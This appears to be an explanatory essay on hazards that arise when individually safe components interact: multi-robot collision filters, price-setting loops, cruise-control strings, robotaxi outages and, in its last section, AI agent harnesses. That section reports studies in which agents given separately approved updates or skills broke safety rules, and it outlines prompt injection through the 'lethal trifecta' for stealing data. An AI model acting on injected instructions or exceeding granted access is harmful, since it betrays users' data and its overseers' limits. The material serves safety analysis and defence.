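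Without a filter, every run included a violation, meaning that something came closer than its keep-out distance. With OntoCBF, 22 of the 100 runs with the original team included one. On a floor four times as large, with 32 robots, 70 runs did. Size alone explains most of that increase, since four independent warehouses with a 22% chance each would produce at least one violation about 63% of the time. But the number of separate violations rose from 45 to 282, more than the roughly 180 that four copies of the small warehouse would have produced.

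In the four scenarios Wu and colleagues analyzed, violations began 466 times. Each time, a robot involved in the violation had experienced a conflict within the previous second. By comparison, at a typical moment, only 1.9% to 3.3% of robots had experienced a conflict in the past second. Conflicts made up 98% of the cases in which the filter found no acceptable command. In the rest, a barrier had already become negative.

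The perfect score is less surprising given a proof by Wu and colleagues that, in continuous time, their filter can lose safety only after a conflict. This is because the filter never overestimates a robot's braking ability and every new constraint starts with a positive barrier. The simulation ran in 0.05-second steps, so the score is useful evidence that the theory still holds under this approximation. It does not show that conflicts cause most robot accidents in general, since other filters can also fail by leaving out a constraint or overestimating braking ability.

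Conflicts also arose far more often than violations. With the original team, the filter found no acceptable command in about 1.2% of the time steps in which a robot had a constraint to obey. That is up to 77 steps per run, compared with 45 violations across all 100 runs. Many of these steps must belong to the same encounter, but most conflicts probably passed without a violation.

Few of the violations resembled the example of three robots in a line. Most conflicts arose when people closed in on a drone or on a robot carrying a hazardous load. Robots were within the keep-out distance of other robots for an average of 0.1 time steps or less per run. In 56% to 68% of violations, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began. At its deepest, the median intrusion was 10% to 17% of the keep-out distance. The simulations therefore give good evidence that conflicts occur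 when robots work among people who ignore them, but little evidence that three robots often trap one another.

Some conflicts come from the way robots share the work of avoiding collisions, and a better division would resolve them. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a drone hovers with a person standing 1.11 metres in front of it, while a second drone approaches from 0.8 metres behind at 1 m/s. The filter divides the braking equally between the drones, so the hovering one must accelerate forwards at 0.5 m/s² or more. To protect the person, it must also accelerate backwards at 0.3 m/s² or more, and it can't do both. But if the rear drone brakes at 1.4 m/s² and the front one accelerates backwards at 0.35 m/s², they satisfy every constraint.

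Wu and colleagues checked 78,837 states that the original team passed through. In 94.4% of them, some set of commands for the whole team satisfied every barrier rule. In 92.4% of all the states, each robot could also find an acceptable command using its fixed share of the work. No joint solution existed in 5.6% of the states, but a collision may still have been avoidable in some of these, because the barrier rules take effect before a collision is certain and the test assumed that every person would accelerate in the worst possible direction.

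Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, divided the work according to what each robot could manage at that moment. This cut the number of simulated runs with violations from 118 to 24 out of 160, but their test of whether a joint solution exists covers only the present instant.

### Deciding who avoids whom

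Pairwise reachability guarantees that each vehicle can avoid one other, whatever that other vehicle does, but offers no guarantee when a vehicle must avoid two others at once. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) presents a method that guarantees safety for three vehicles. The simulated vehicles travel at constant speed and can turn but not stop.

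Chen and colleagues added a coordinator that repeatedly decides who should avoid whom. It follows two rules:

1. Each vehicle avoids at most one other vehicle.
2. In each pair, at most one vehicle avoids the other, so that the two don't waste effort on the same problem.

Three vehicles form three pairs, so the rules can cover every pair if vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1. The paper proves that this keeps all three safe if each can avoid its assigned neighbour at the start. It gives no guarantee for larger groups, which have more pairs than the method can cover. Four vehicles form six pairs and eight form 28, but each vehicle can still cover only one pair.

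The assignments must also stay consistent. While vehicle 1 is avoiding vehicle 2, vehicle 2 may turn in a way that leaves it unable to avoid vehicle 1 by itself. If the two swapped roles at that moment, neither could guarantee that they stay apart. The coordinator prevents this with fixed priorities. The three assignments in the cycle score 36, 25 and 16 points, and the reverse assignments score 9, 4 and 1. The coordinator chooses the permitted combination with the highest total, so a reverse assignment never replaces one from the cycle that is still needed.

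In a simpler method simulated for comparison, each vehicle avoids whichever neighbour currently poses the greatest danger. In one run with three vehicles, vehicles 1 and 3 turned to avoid each other while vehicles 2 and 3 drew closer. Vehicles 2 and 3 then turned to avoid each other, which brought vehicles 1 and 3 closer again. The vehicles kept switching between these two responses until they entered each other's danger zones.

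In 200 simulations for each team size from three to eight, the vehicles started around a circle, pointing roughly at its centre. With the coordinator, far more vehicles reached their targets without entering a danger zone than with the simpler method, and violations occurred much less often. In teams of three, every vehicle using the coordinator succeeded. Coordination added little computation time. An average run with eight vehicles took 25.5 seconds, compared with 22.9 for the simpler method.

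This guarantee is compatible with Wu and colleagues' proof because it starts from a stricter condition. Each vehicle must be able to avoid its assigned neighbour unaided, even if that neighbour chases it. The left robot in the earlier example could not do this. If it braked at 1 m/s² while the middle robot accelerated towards it at the same rate, the gap would keep closing at 0.5 m/s. Chen and colleagues count each vehicle's ability to manoeuvre only once, whereas the pairwise barriers use the middle robot's braking twice. The drawback is that vehicles must start avoiding each other sooner.

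### What has become possible since 2016

Restricting how larger groups move can protect them. Shih and El Ghaoui (2021), in *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets*, guarantee safety for any number of vehicles by dividing them into a few teams. The vehicles in a team start with the same heading and always carry out the same command, so the distances between them never change. The coordinator can then treat each team as one large vehicle with a wider danger zone. In a simulation, 15 vehicles in three teams visited all their targets without a safety violation. The method suits fleets that can fly in formation, but each team has to travel together to all of its members' targets. Earlier researchers had guaranteed safety for four vehicles without formations, but only if a vehicle could be removed from the airspace when the others couldn't resolve a conflict.

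Other researchers have tried to calculate the danger to three vehicles directly. Bansal and Tomlin trained a neural network for about 20 hours to approximate the full nine-number problem. In their example, a hostile aircraft pursues two others that are trying to avoid both the pursuer and each other. The network found unsafe states that the pairwise calculations had missed. In some of them, the pursuer could force the two fleeing aircraft to collide, because the best escape from the pursuer led one into the path of the other.

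A neural network makes errors, so this method offers no guarantee by itself. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes a way to check such a network's results. For three vehicles, the network had labelled some states safe that led to collisions, and the check removed 26% of the supposedly safe region. When a million states from the remaining region were tested, about five led to a violation. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) also uses three vehicles as its main example, and aims for a safe region with a probabilistic guarantee. These results cover three vehicles with simple equations of motion, and a larger group would need a new calculation.

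Choi and colleagues aim to keep vehicles out of "leaky corners", their term for states that every pairwise check accepts but from which some violation is unavoidable. In their example, one air taxi meets two others ahead of it. The aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and can turn by only about six degrees per second. Pairwise filters keep the aircraft far enough apart if only one of the others is present. When both are present, all three pairs still start inside their pairwise safe sets, but the aircraft come too close despite taking evasive action.

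They prove that an aircraft can avoid conflicts of its own if it has at most one close neighbour and all the others are far enough away to keep clear of it whatever it does. For a required separation of 2,200 feet, that distance is about 4,600 feet. They then trained a control policy by trial and error, with a penalty whenever an aircraft approached others while more than one was within that range. A pairwise filter still corrected the policy's commands.

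In simulations of eight air taxis merging into one route, aircraft were too close together in 0.021% of the recorded data under a new policy trained with safety information, compared with 0.055% under a policy trained without it. Aircraft had several close neighbours slightly more often under the new policy (3.2% of the time, compared with 2.4%), so the improvement did not come simply from avoiding crowds. When 16 aircraft flew on two crossing routes, the rates were almost the same (0.056% with the new policy and 0.058% without it), but trips took about a third less time under the new policy.

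The result was clearer in simulations of small drones. With four drones, an older pairwise filter and the new method both prevented every violation. With eight, the older filter let drones get too close together in 8.8% of the data, while the new method still prevented every violation. The number of drones may not explain the whole difference, because the older filter also ignores limits on how hard a drone can accelerate.

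Choi and colleagues also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. With their policy, the drones finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from the others and that drone missed a waypoint. Both flights were safe, so the test shows a gain in efficiency rather than in safety. An external motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so the test did not include errors from onboard sensors.

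Most of the other evidence on three or more robots comes from simulations of much simpler machines. Wu and colleagues model each robot as a point on a flat floor that accelerates exactly as commanded, and Chen, Shih and El Ghaoui model vehicles that never change speed. Even Choi and colleagues' proof covers only conflicts involving the aircraft at the centre of an encounter. Its neighbours may still conflict with each other, a problem Choi and colleagues leave open because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly to analyze each one.

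## How do machines that each work correctly disrupt one another?

Robots can trap one another when they run out of room, but machines can also disrupt one another while staying well apart. They may react to each other in a way that makes a small disturbance grow each time. They may also need the same limited resource at the same time, such as a stretch of road or a person who answers their questions. An engineer who tests one machine alone can miss both problems, because nothing in the test reacts to the machine or competes with it.

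### Loop gain

A machine's gain is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. A pricing program that adds $2 to its price whenever a competitor adds $1 has a gain of 2. If two machines react to each other, a disturbance passes through both and comes back multiplied by the product of their gains, which engineers call the loop gain.

With gains of 2 and 0.4, the loop gain is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A disturbance of 1 comes back as 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and after ten rounds 0.11 remains. Even if the original and all its returns add up, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original disturbance. With gains of 2 and 0.6, the loop gain is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and a disturbance of 1 grows to more than 6 after ten rounds.

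Under the small-gain condition, disturbances die out if the loop gain is below one. Each machine's gain here is the largest ratio it can produce for any input. The machine with a gain of 2 is the same in both pairs, so nobody can tell from that machine alone whether the loop will settle. A component gate that rejected every machine with a gain of one or more would also block the harmless pair.

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. Suppose a heating controller responds to each degree of error with enough heat to warm the room by five degrees if the heat stayed on. The loop gain is 5, but the room settles at the right temperature because it warms gradually and the controller reduces the heat as the error shrinks. If the controller used readings that were hours old, each correction would arrive too late and the temperature would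 swing further every time. The condition ignores the direction and timing of a reaction, so applying it requires little knowledge of the machines, but many loops that work well do not meet it.

### The $23 million textbook

In 2011 Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook by Peter Lawrence. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy. Eisen followed their prices and worked out how each seller set them. According to his account, which Adweek quotes, profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

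The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day and slightly more than doubled every three days (1.268³ ≈ 2.04). At that rate, a price of $135 would pass $23 million in about 51 days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.2706 times profnath's.

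Both rules made commercial sense. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more than its competitor because it had no copy and would have to buy one if a customer ordered it.

A tester could have given each program a fixed competing price of $100. One would have set its price at $99.83 and the other at $127.06, and neither price would have risen further. Running the two programs against each other for a week would have exposed the spiral. So would multiplying their price ratios, 0.9983 and 1.2706, because a product above 1 means that prices rise with each round. Neither program was designed to raise the market price, so this differs from price coordination by AI agents.

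A loop gain below one would not have guaranteed a sensible price either. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the loop gain would have been 0.9966, and prices would have halved about every 204 rounds until the book was almost free. A maximum and a minimum price in each program would have limited how far prices could rise or fall. An inspector can check each program separately for such limits, but they do not prevent the spiral itself.

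### Why a line of cars can amplify braking

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen gap behind the car in front. In a line of such cars, each one reacts only to the car ahead, so a disturbance travels only backwards, but changes in its size compound from car to car. If every car slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the slowdown is about 2.6 times as large after ten cars (1.1¹⁰). If every car slows by 10% less, about 35% of it remains. A line is string stable if disturbances shrink on their way to the last car, and string unstable if some of them grow.

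A car can amplify a slowdown without any fault in its brakes or sensors. When the car ahead slows, the follower takes a moment to respond, and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, the follower has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while. The next car back then reacts to this deeper slowdown.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each car followed a lead car through planned speed changes while satellite receivers recorded both cars' positions and speeds. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles. The researchers then fitted this equation to each car's behavior:

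acceleration = k₁ × (gap − s₀ − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

- s₀ is the gap the car would keep when stationary.
- T is the additional time gap it tries to keep while moving, in seconds.
- k₁ is the strength of its reaction to a wrong gap.
- k₂ is the strength of its reaction to a difference in speed.

The model also includes a delay, between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds in these cars, before the system responds to the gap and the speed ahead. Without that delay, cars following the equation never amplify a regular rise and fall in speed if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. A full-size sedan at its closest following setting had k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and T = 0.819, which gives 0.59. Across all seven cars at their closest and widest settings, the values range from 0.30 to 0.89. The delay makes stability harder to achieve, and using the full model, Gunter and colleagues found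 that strings of each car were unstable at both settings.

They confirmed this on the road with seven of the full-size sedans following a lead vehicle. The line was travelling at 50 mph when the leader slowed by 6 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead of it, by an average of 23%, and the last slowed by about 25 mph. That took it below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, so the system switched off and the driver took over. A simulation with the fitted equation had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph.

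Such a car could pass a safety check that had it follow one other car and tested only whether it kept a safe distance. The eight-vehicle drive exposed the instability directly, but Gunter and colleagues had already found it by measuring amplification with just two cars on the road. If every car reduces the speed changes it receives, whatever their rate, a line of any length is string stable. A check on a single car can therefore prevent this hazard if it limits how much the car amplifies speed changes as well as testing its following distance.

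The car models differed widely in simulations. With one mid-size SUV at its closest setting, the simulated test failed in any line of more than four vehicles. With the hybrid hatchback, lines of up to 15 ran without failure. A run failed when a car slowed below the minimum speed for cruise control or a gap reached zero. The simulations left out automatic emergency braking, so a gap of zero does not mean real cars would have crashed.

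Cruise control with string instability isn't necessarily worse than a human driver, because people also amplify slowdowns and create traffic jams that seem to have no cause. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), which found the same instability in an electric luxury sedan, makes no claim about which is worse. Gunter and colleagues note that commercial systems might still improve traffic if they amplify disturbances less than people do. Their results describe 2018 models from two makes and do not establish how newer cars behave.

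One car can also compensate for others. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single autonomous car eliminated stop-and-go waves on a circular track. On such a track the first car follows the last, so the gains of all the cars multiply. If 20 cars each amplify a slowdown by 5%, the loop gain is about 2.65. Adding one car that passes on only a third of the slowdown reduces the loop gain to 0.88.

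### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In uncertain cases, a car can request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the approach had worked in smaller outages.

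Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some traffic lights were out by noon that day, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to their depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

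Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were not at dark lights, and Waymo says ordinary traffic may have caused some of them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

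*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles.

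The overload also spread to Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA warns that its records probably miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than recording them. It also warns that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut.

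### How a small queue becomes a blocked street

Companies do not publish enough data to reconstruct Waymo's queue. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistants, but none disclosed how often those assistants step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43.

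As an illustration with invented request rates, suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, a staffing ratio close to Waymo's, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The team can answer 40 requests a minute. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving make only 40 requests a minute in total.

| Average driving time between a car's requests | Requests per minute if every car is moving | Cars awaiting an answer | Time from request to answer |
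|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 | about 10 | about half a minute |
| 25 minutes | 32 | about 16 | about half a minute |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

In the third row, 400 moving cars each send a request every ten minutes. That makes 40 requests a minute, the most the assistants can answer, so the other 400 cars stand still. The change is abrupt because cars rarely wait while the team has spare capacity, but waits grow quickly once demand exceeds that capacity. In the last row, each car is more cautious and sends requests twice as often. This may make a car safer when it is alone on the road, but if every car does it, another 200 end up stationary.

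It would take at least about 400 cars to cause a lasting queue at the ten-minute rate. This interaction hazard therefore has an order of roughly 400, and a trial with two, 20 or even 200 cars would not reveal it. Waymo's success in smaller outages fits this pattern.

The calculation leaves out feedback, which could make the real problem worse. A car waiting at a junction slows the traffic around it, including other Waymo cars that may then need help themselves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles every request separately. Smith offered this partly as speculation and also considered other explanations, such as a loss of wireless communication. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the overload explanation.

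A car tested alone would have passed, because it would have stopped at the dark light, asked for confirmation, received it promptly and crossed. Waymo could have found the overload by simulating a citywide blackout and sending requests to its real team of assistants at the rate a full fleet would produce them.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software had apparently not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits the evidence about the queue, but the cars' design also mattered. Smith argues that a car waiting for help should not simply pause in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not. An inspector could test this with one car by leaving its request for help unanswered for ten minutes and watching where it waits. Moving out of the way would not shorten the queue, but it would keep more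 of the street open.

### After the power cut

Waymo staff can now mark the region affected by a blackout, which gives the cars more information about why the lights are out and reduces their requests for confirmation. In the illustration, this is like moving from the third row of the table to the second. An automatic alert now warns the company when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and described more training for its emergency telephone staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. SFCTA reports that the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

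These changes address dark traffic lights, but an earthquake or a large evacuation could disrupt many cars at once for other reasons. SFMTA therefore asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans in joint exercises with city agencies.

Another large stoppage followed on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered for San Francisco's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of battery while idling in the gridlock and then blocked the road further. This is feedback through a shared road, since the jam drained the batteries of cars that then prolonged it. A simulation of a full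 fleet in a jam lasting several hours could reveal this feedback, which an ordinary range test of one car would miss.

The president of the local firefighters' union described a similar chain reaction in lines of driverless cars, where the first car stops and "the rest turn into paperweights". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for stricter rules. EVwire reports that his proposal would require companies to show through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events before they deploy their cars.

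The failure of a shared connection seems to have stopped robotaxis across Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. Some cars stopped on major ring roads, other vehicles ran into the back of several of them, and one passenger was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

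Baidu has not confirmed that explanation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the service returned to some outer districts in August, but that the company had still not published the cause or its fixes. If the explanation is right, this event began with a fault in a shared component, whereas Waymo's assistants were too busy. A car that loses its connection and stops might pass a test that only requires it to avoid a crash. Disconnecting a whole simulated fleet during busy traffic would show how many roads the stopped cars could block. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance safely by itself.

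Some robotaxi problems occur without any interaction between cars in a fleet. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 over trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. A tester can look for the junction problem with one car and one person giving hand signals.

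## Can safe changes to one AI agent be unsafe together?

A single AI agent can also contain an interaction hazard, because people or programs approve its parts separately. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the memory, prompts, skills and tools that determine what the model sees and can do. A memory is a stored fact or a lesson from an earlier task. A prompt is a standing instruction, a skill is a reusable procedure, and a tool is a program the model can run, such as one that makes payments.

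Some agents now update their own harness. After a task, software reviews the agent's actions and results, then saves a new memory, rewrites a prompt, or adds a skill or tool. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, study how these updates interact. The updates don't change the language model, so a safety test of the model alone would not reveal any difference.

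In their example, a rule in the harness lets every member of an authorized group use the bank accounts on a list. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and an update to the agent's memory adds the company's account to the list. Each update is harmless without the other. Together they let Bob use the account, although nobody decided that he should.

The hazard has an interaction order of two if the rule was already in place, or three if someone also approves the rule separately. An administrator could catch it by listing who can reach each account after every change. This is a joint check because the result depends on the group, the list and the rule.

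### Four versions of the same agent

To test whether real updates fail this way, Zhang and colleagues collected updates from four published methods: ReasoningBank for memories, GEPA for prompts, Voyager for skills and Alita for tools. They put the updates into one shared harness and ran every test with Qwen3-32B, a language model released in 2025. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm, and the tests included no attacker.

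For each user request, they took two updates to different parts of the harness and ran the agent in four configurations:

- with neither update;
- with only the first;
- with only the second;
- with both.

A case was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could still do the requested task with each update alone. An eligible case counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run showed that the violation depended on having both.

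They also tested sets of three updates, which have eight configurations. The seven with fewer than three updates had to be safe and useful, so any failure with all three was irreducible, meaning that no single update or pair could account for it.

| Benchmark | Updates combined | Cases tested | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
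| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5% |

In the AgentDojo cases, a user asked a banking agent to calculate a refund. Agent Security Bench has ten agents with different jobs, such as finance, medicine and system administration. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one new tool with serious effects, such as shutting down systems or changing grades, then set it ordinary tasks. They removed four tasks whose wording might have authorized using the tool. Agent-SafetyBench produced only nine eligible sets of three updates out of 637, too few for a useful three-way test.

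Testing the complete agent after each update could still miss these failures, because a test covers only the combinations of updates that its tasks use. Two updates can be in the same harness for months before a task uses both.

### Were the single updates really safe?

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can respond safely to a request on one run and unsafely on the next. An update that causes a violation once in 50 runs will usually look safe in a short test. Zhang and colleagues do not state in the paper or its appendices how many times they ran each configuration or what settings controlled the randomness.

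If each configuration was run only once, chance alone could produce some of these results. Suppose the agent has a 1.5% chance of a violation in every configuration, whatever its updates. About 96% of cases would pass all three safety checks (0.985³), and 1.5% of those would then fail with both updates, even though the updates don't interact. That 1.5% matches the failure rate on Agent Security Bench.

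A slightly unsafe tool could have the same effect on AgentDojo, where every pair included the same new tool. If the tool alone caused violations 14% of the time, 86% of cases would pass the check on the tool. Of those, 14% would then fail when the tool was tested with the second update, even if that update did nothing.

Zhang and colleagues answer part of this objection by inspecting each run to see which tools the agent used, what information it gave them, and what changed as a result. This is strong evidence when the violation requires something from each update. For example, Bob cannot use an account that is not on the list, however often the agent runs. The evidence is weaker when one update supplies a tool and the other only makes the model more likely to use it, because the model might have used the tool on another run without the second update. Zhang and colleagues do not report how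 many of their 61 failures were of each kind.

Repeated runs would settle the matter. One safe run is weak evidence of safety, since it takes about 300 safe runs in a row to be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. It would take less compute to rerun only the 61 failures, perhaps 100 times in each configuration, and compare the rates.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with pairs of skills in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. One skill could only look things up, and the other could act, for example by changing access permissions or network settings. They ran 150 cases five times each on nine language models. The agents caused the specified harm in none of the runs with only the lookup skill, 1.4% of those with only the action skill, and 33.6% of those with both. The pairwise interaction term can also be calculated from rates, and here it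 is 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points.

Random variation cannot explain a gap that large. A few safe runs are also weak evidence, since a skill that causes harm in 1.4% of runs would pass five in a row about 93% of the time. But the scoring partly guarantees the low rates for single skills, because a run counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target that the lookup skill had found. The test therefore does not show that the action skill is harmless in other ways.

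The model mattered as much as the skills. With both skills installed, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. A company that approves a pair of skills with one model therefore needs to test the pair again when it changes the model. Results from Qwen3-32B alone are also weak evidence of how often other models would fail.

In another test, Xie and colleagues asked five models to install a harmful skill. On average, the models did so in 1.1% of trials, but in 83.9% when a separate review skill, acting as a safety check, had first endorsed it. This is not a pure interaction hazard, because the installed skill was itself harmful and a good component gate could have rejected it. But the review skill would have passed an inspection that looked only at what it did directly.

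Whether a change is safe alone also depends on what people ask the agent to do. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares how agents with and without ordinary, well-meant skills respond to harmful requests, and finds that the skills can make agents more likely to carry them out. Zhang and colleagues counted an update as safe if it was safe for the request in that case, so some of their eligible updates might have been unsafe alone with a different request.

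### Why these are not failure rates for deployed agents

Zhang and colleagues write that they chose their cases to find out whether these failures can happen at all, not to estimate how common the failures are in any deployed system.

The 600 AgentDojo cases come from 60 versions of one refund task, each tested with the same ten pairs of updates, so the 22 failures may be a few interactions that occurred repeatedly. The three-way cases are even more alike because the researchers had only one memory update and one tool update for this benchmark. All 15 three-way failures must therefore include both, along with one of nine prompt updates.

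On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 52%, even if the cases were independent. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers chose to give each agent a powerful tool that its tasks did not need, which companies might do routinely or never.

The percentages also cover only the eligible cases, which made up 26% of the AgentDojo cases and 6% of the Agent-SafetyBench cases. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the others were unsafe and how many failed at the task. A company with looser checks would let through more updates that are unsafe by themselves, and those would add a different kind of failure.

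Real rates could be higher, because each case here involves two or three updates, while an agent that keeps learning may collect hundreds, with many more possible combinations. They could also be lower, because most of those updates may never affect the same task and a company can restrict what its agent can do. Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that checks combinations while the agent works.

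The inspected runs and the much larger effect found by Xie and colleagues still make it very likely that two parts of a harness can pass separate checks and fail when combined. The evidence for three-way interactions is weaker because it consists of 18 failures, most from one task.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A better-understood three-way hazard comes from an agent's permissions. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains, an attacker can steal a user's data through an agent that has all three of these:

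- access to private data, such as the user's files or email;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an outsider could have written;
- a way to send information to the outside.

The danger arises because language models receive the user's instructions and the content of a web page or email as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably tell which instructions to obey. An outsider who plants instructions in that content may therefore be able to direct the agent. This attack is called prompt injection.

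Each permission is ordinary, and an email assistant can hardly work without all three. Based on this idea, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of the three in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The table uses Meta's example of an email agent to show why removing any one permission prevents the theft.

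| Permission removed | Change to the email agent | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads email only from trusted senders | The attacker's instructions never reach the model | The agent sends private data to the wrong person by mistake |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no real data | There is nothing worth stealing | The attacker makes the agent send spam |
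| Way to send data out | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | The data cannot reach the attacker | The attacker distorts the agent's summaries |

The three permissions form a minimal unsafe set, meaning that an outsider could steal private data if the agent had all three, but not if it had only two of them. An inspector who checked every pair of permissions would therefore find no way for this theft to happen.

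Some other hazards need only two of the three properties. Meta widened the third property to include any action that changes something, such as deleting a file or making a purchase. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he soon added the correction that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Limiting an agent to two of the properties therefore prevents the three-way hazard of data theft, but not this two-way hazard.

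*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a prompt injection does real harm only if it moves private data somewhere it should not go, or lets untrusted content trigger an action the agent was not supposed to take. The simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) had no private data, so the full trifecta could not arise. But its agents read one another's messages and had tools that changed their world, which is enough for the two-way hazard.

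Meta's limit is harder to apply to self-updating agents because the limit covers a single session. If an agent reads an outsider's text in one session and saves part of it as a memory, that text can reappear in a later session where the agent has private data and a way to send it out. Each session may seem to stay within the limit unless someone treats saved memories as possibly untrusted.

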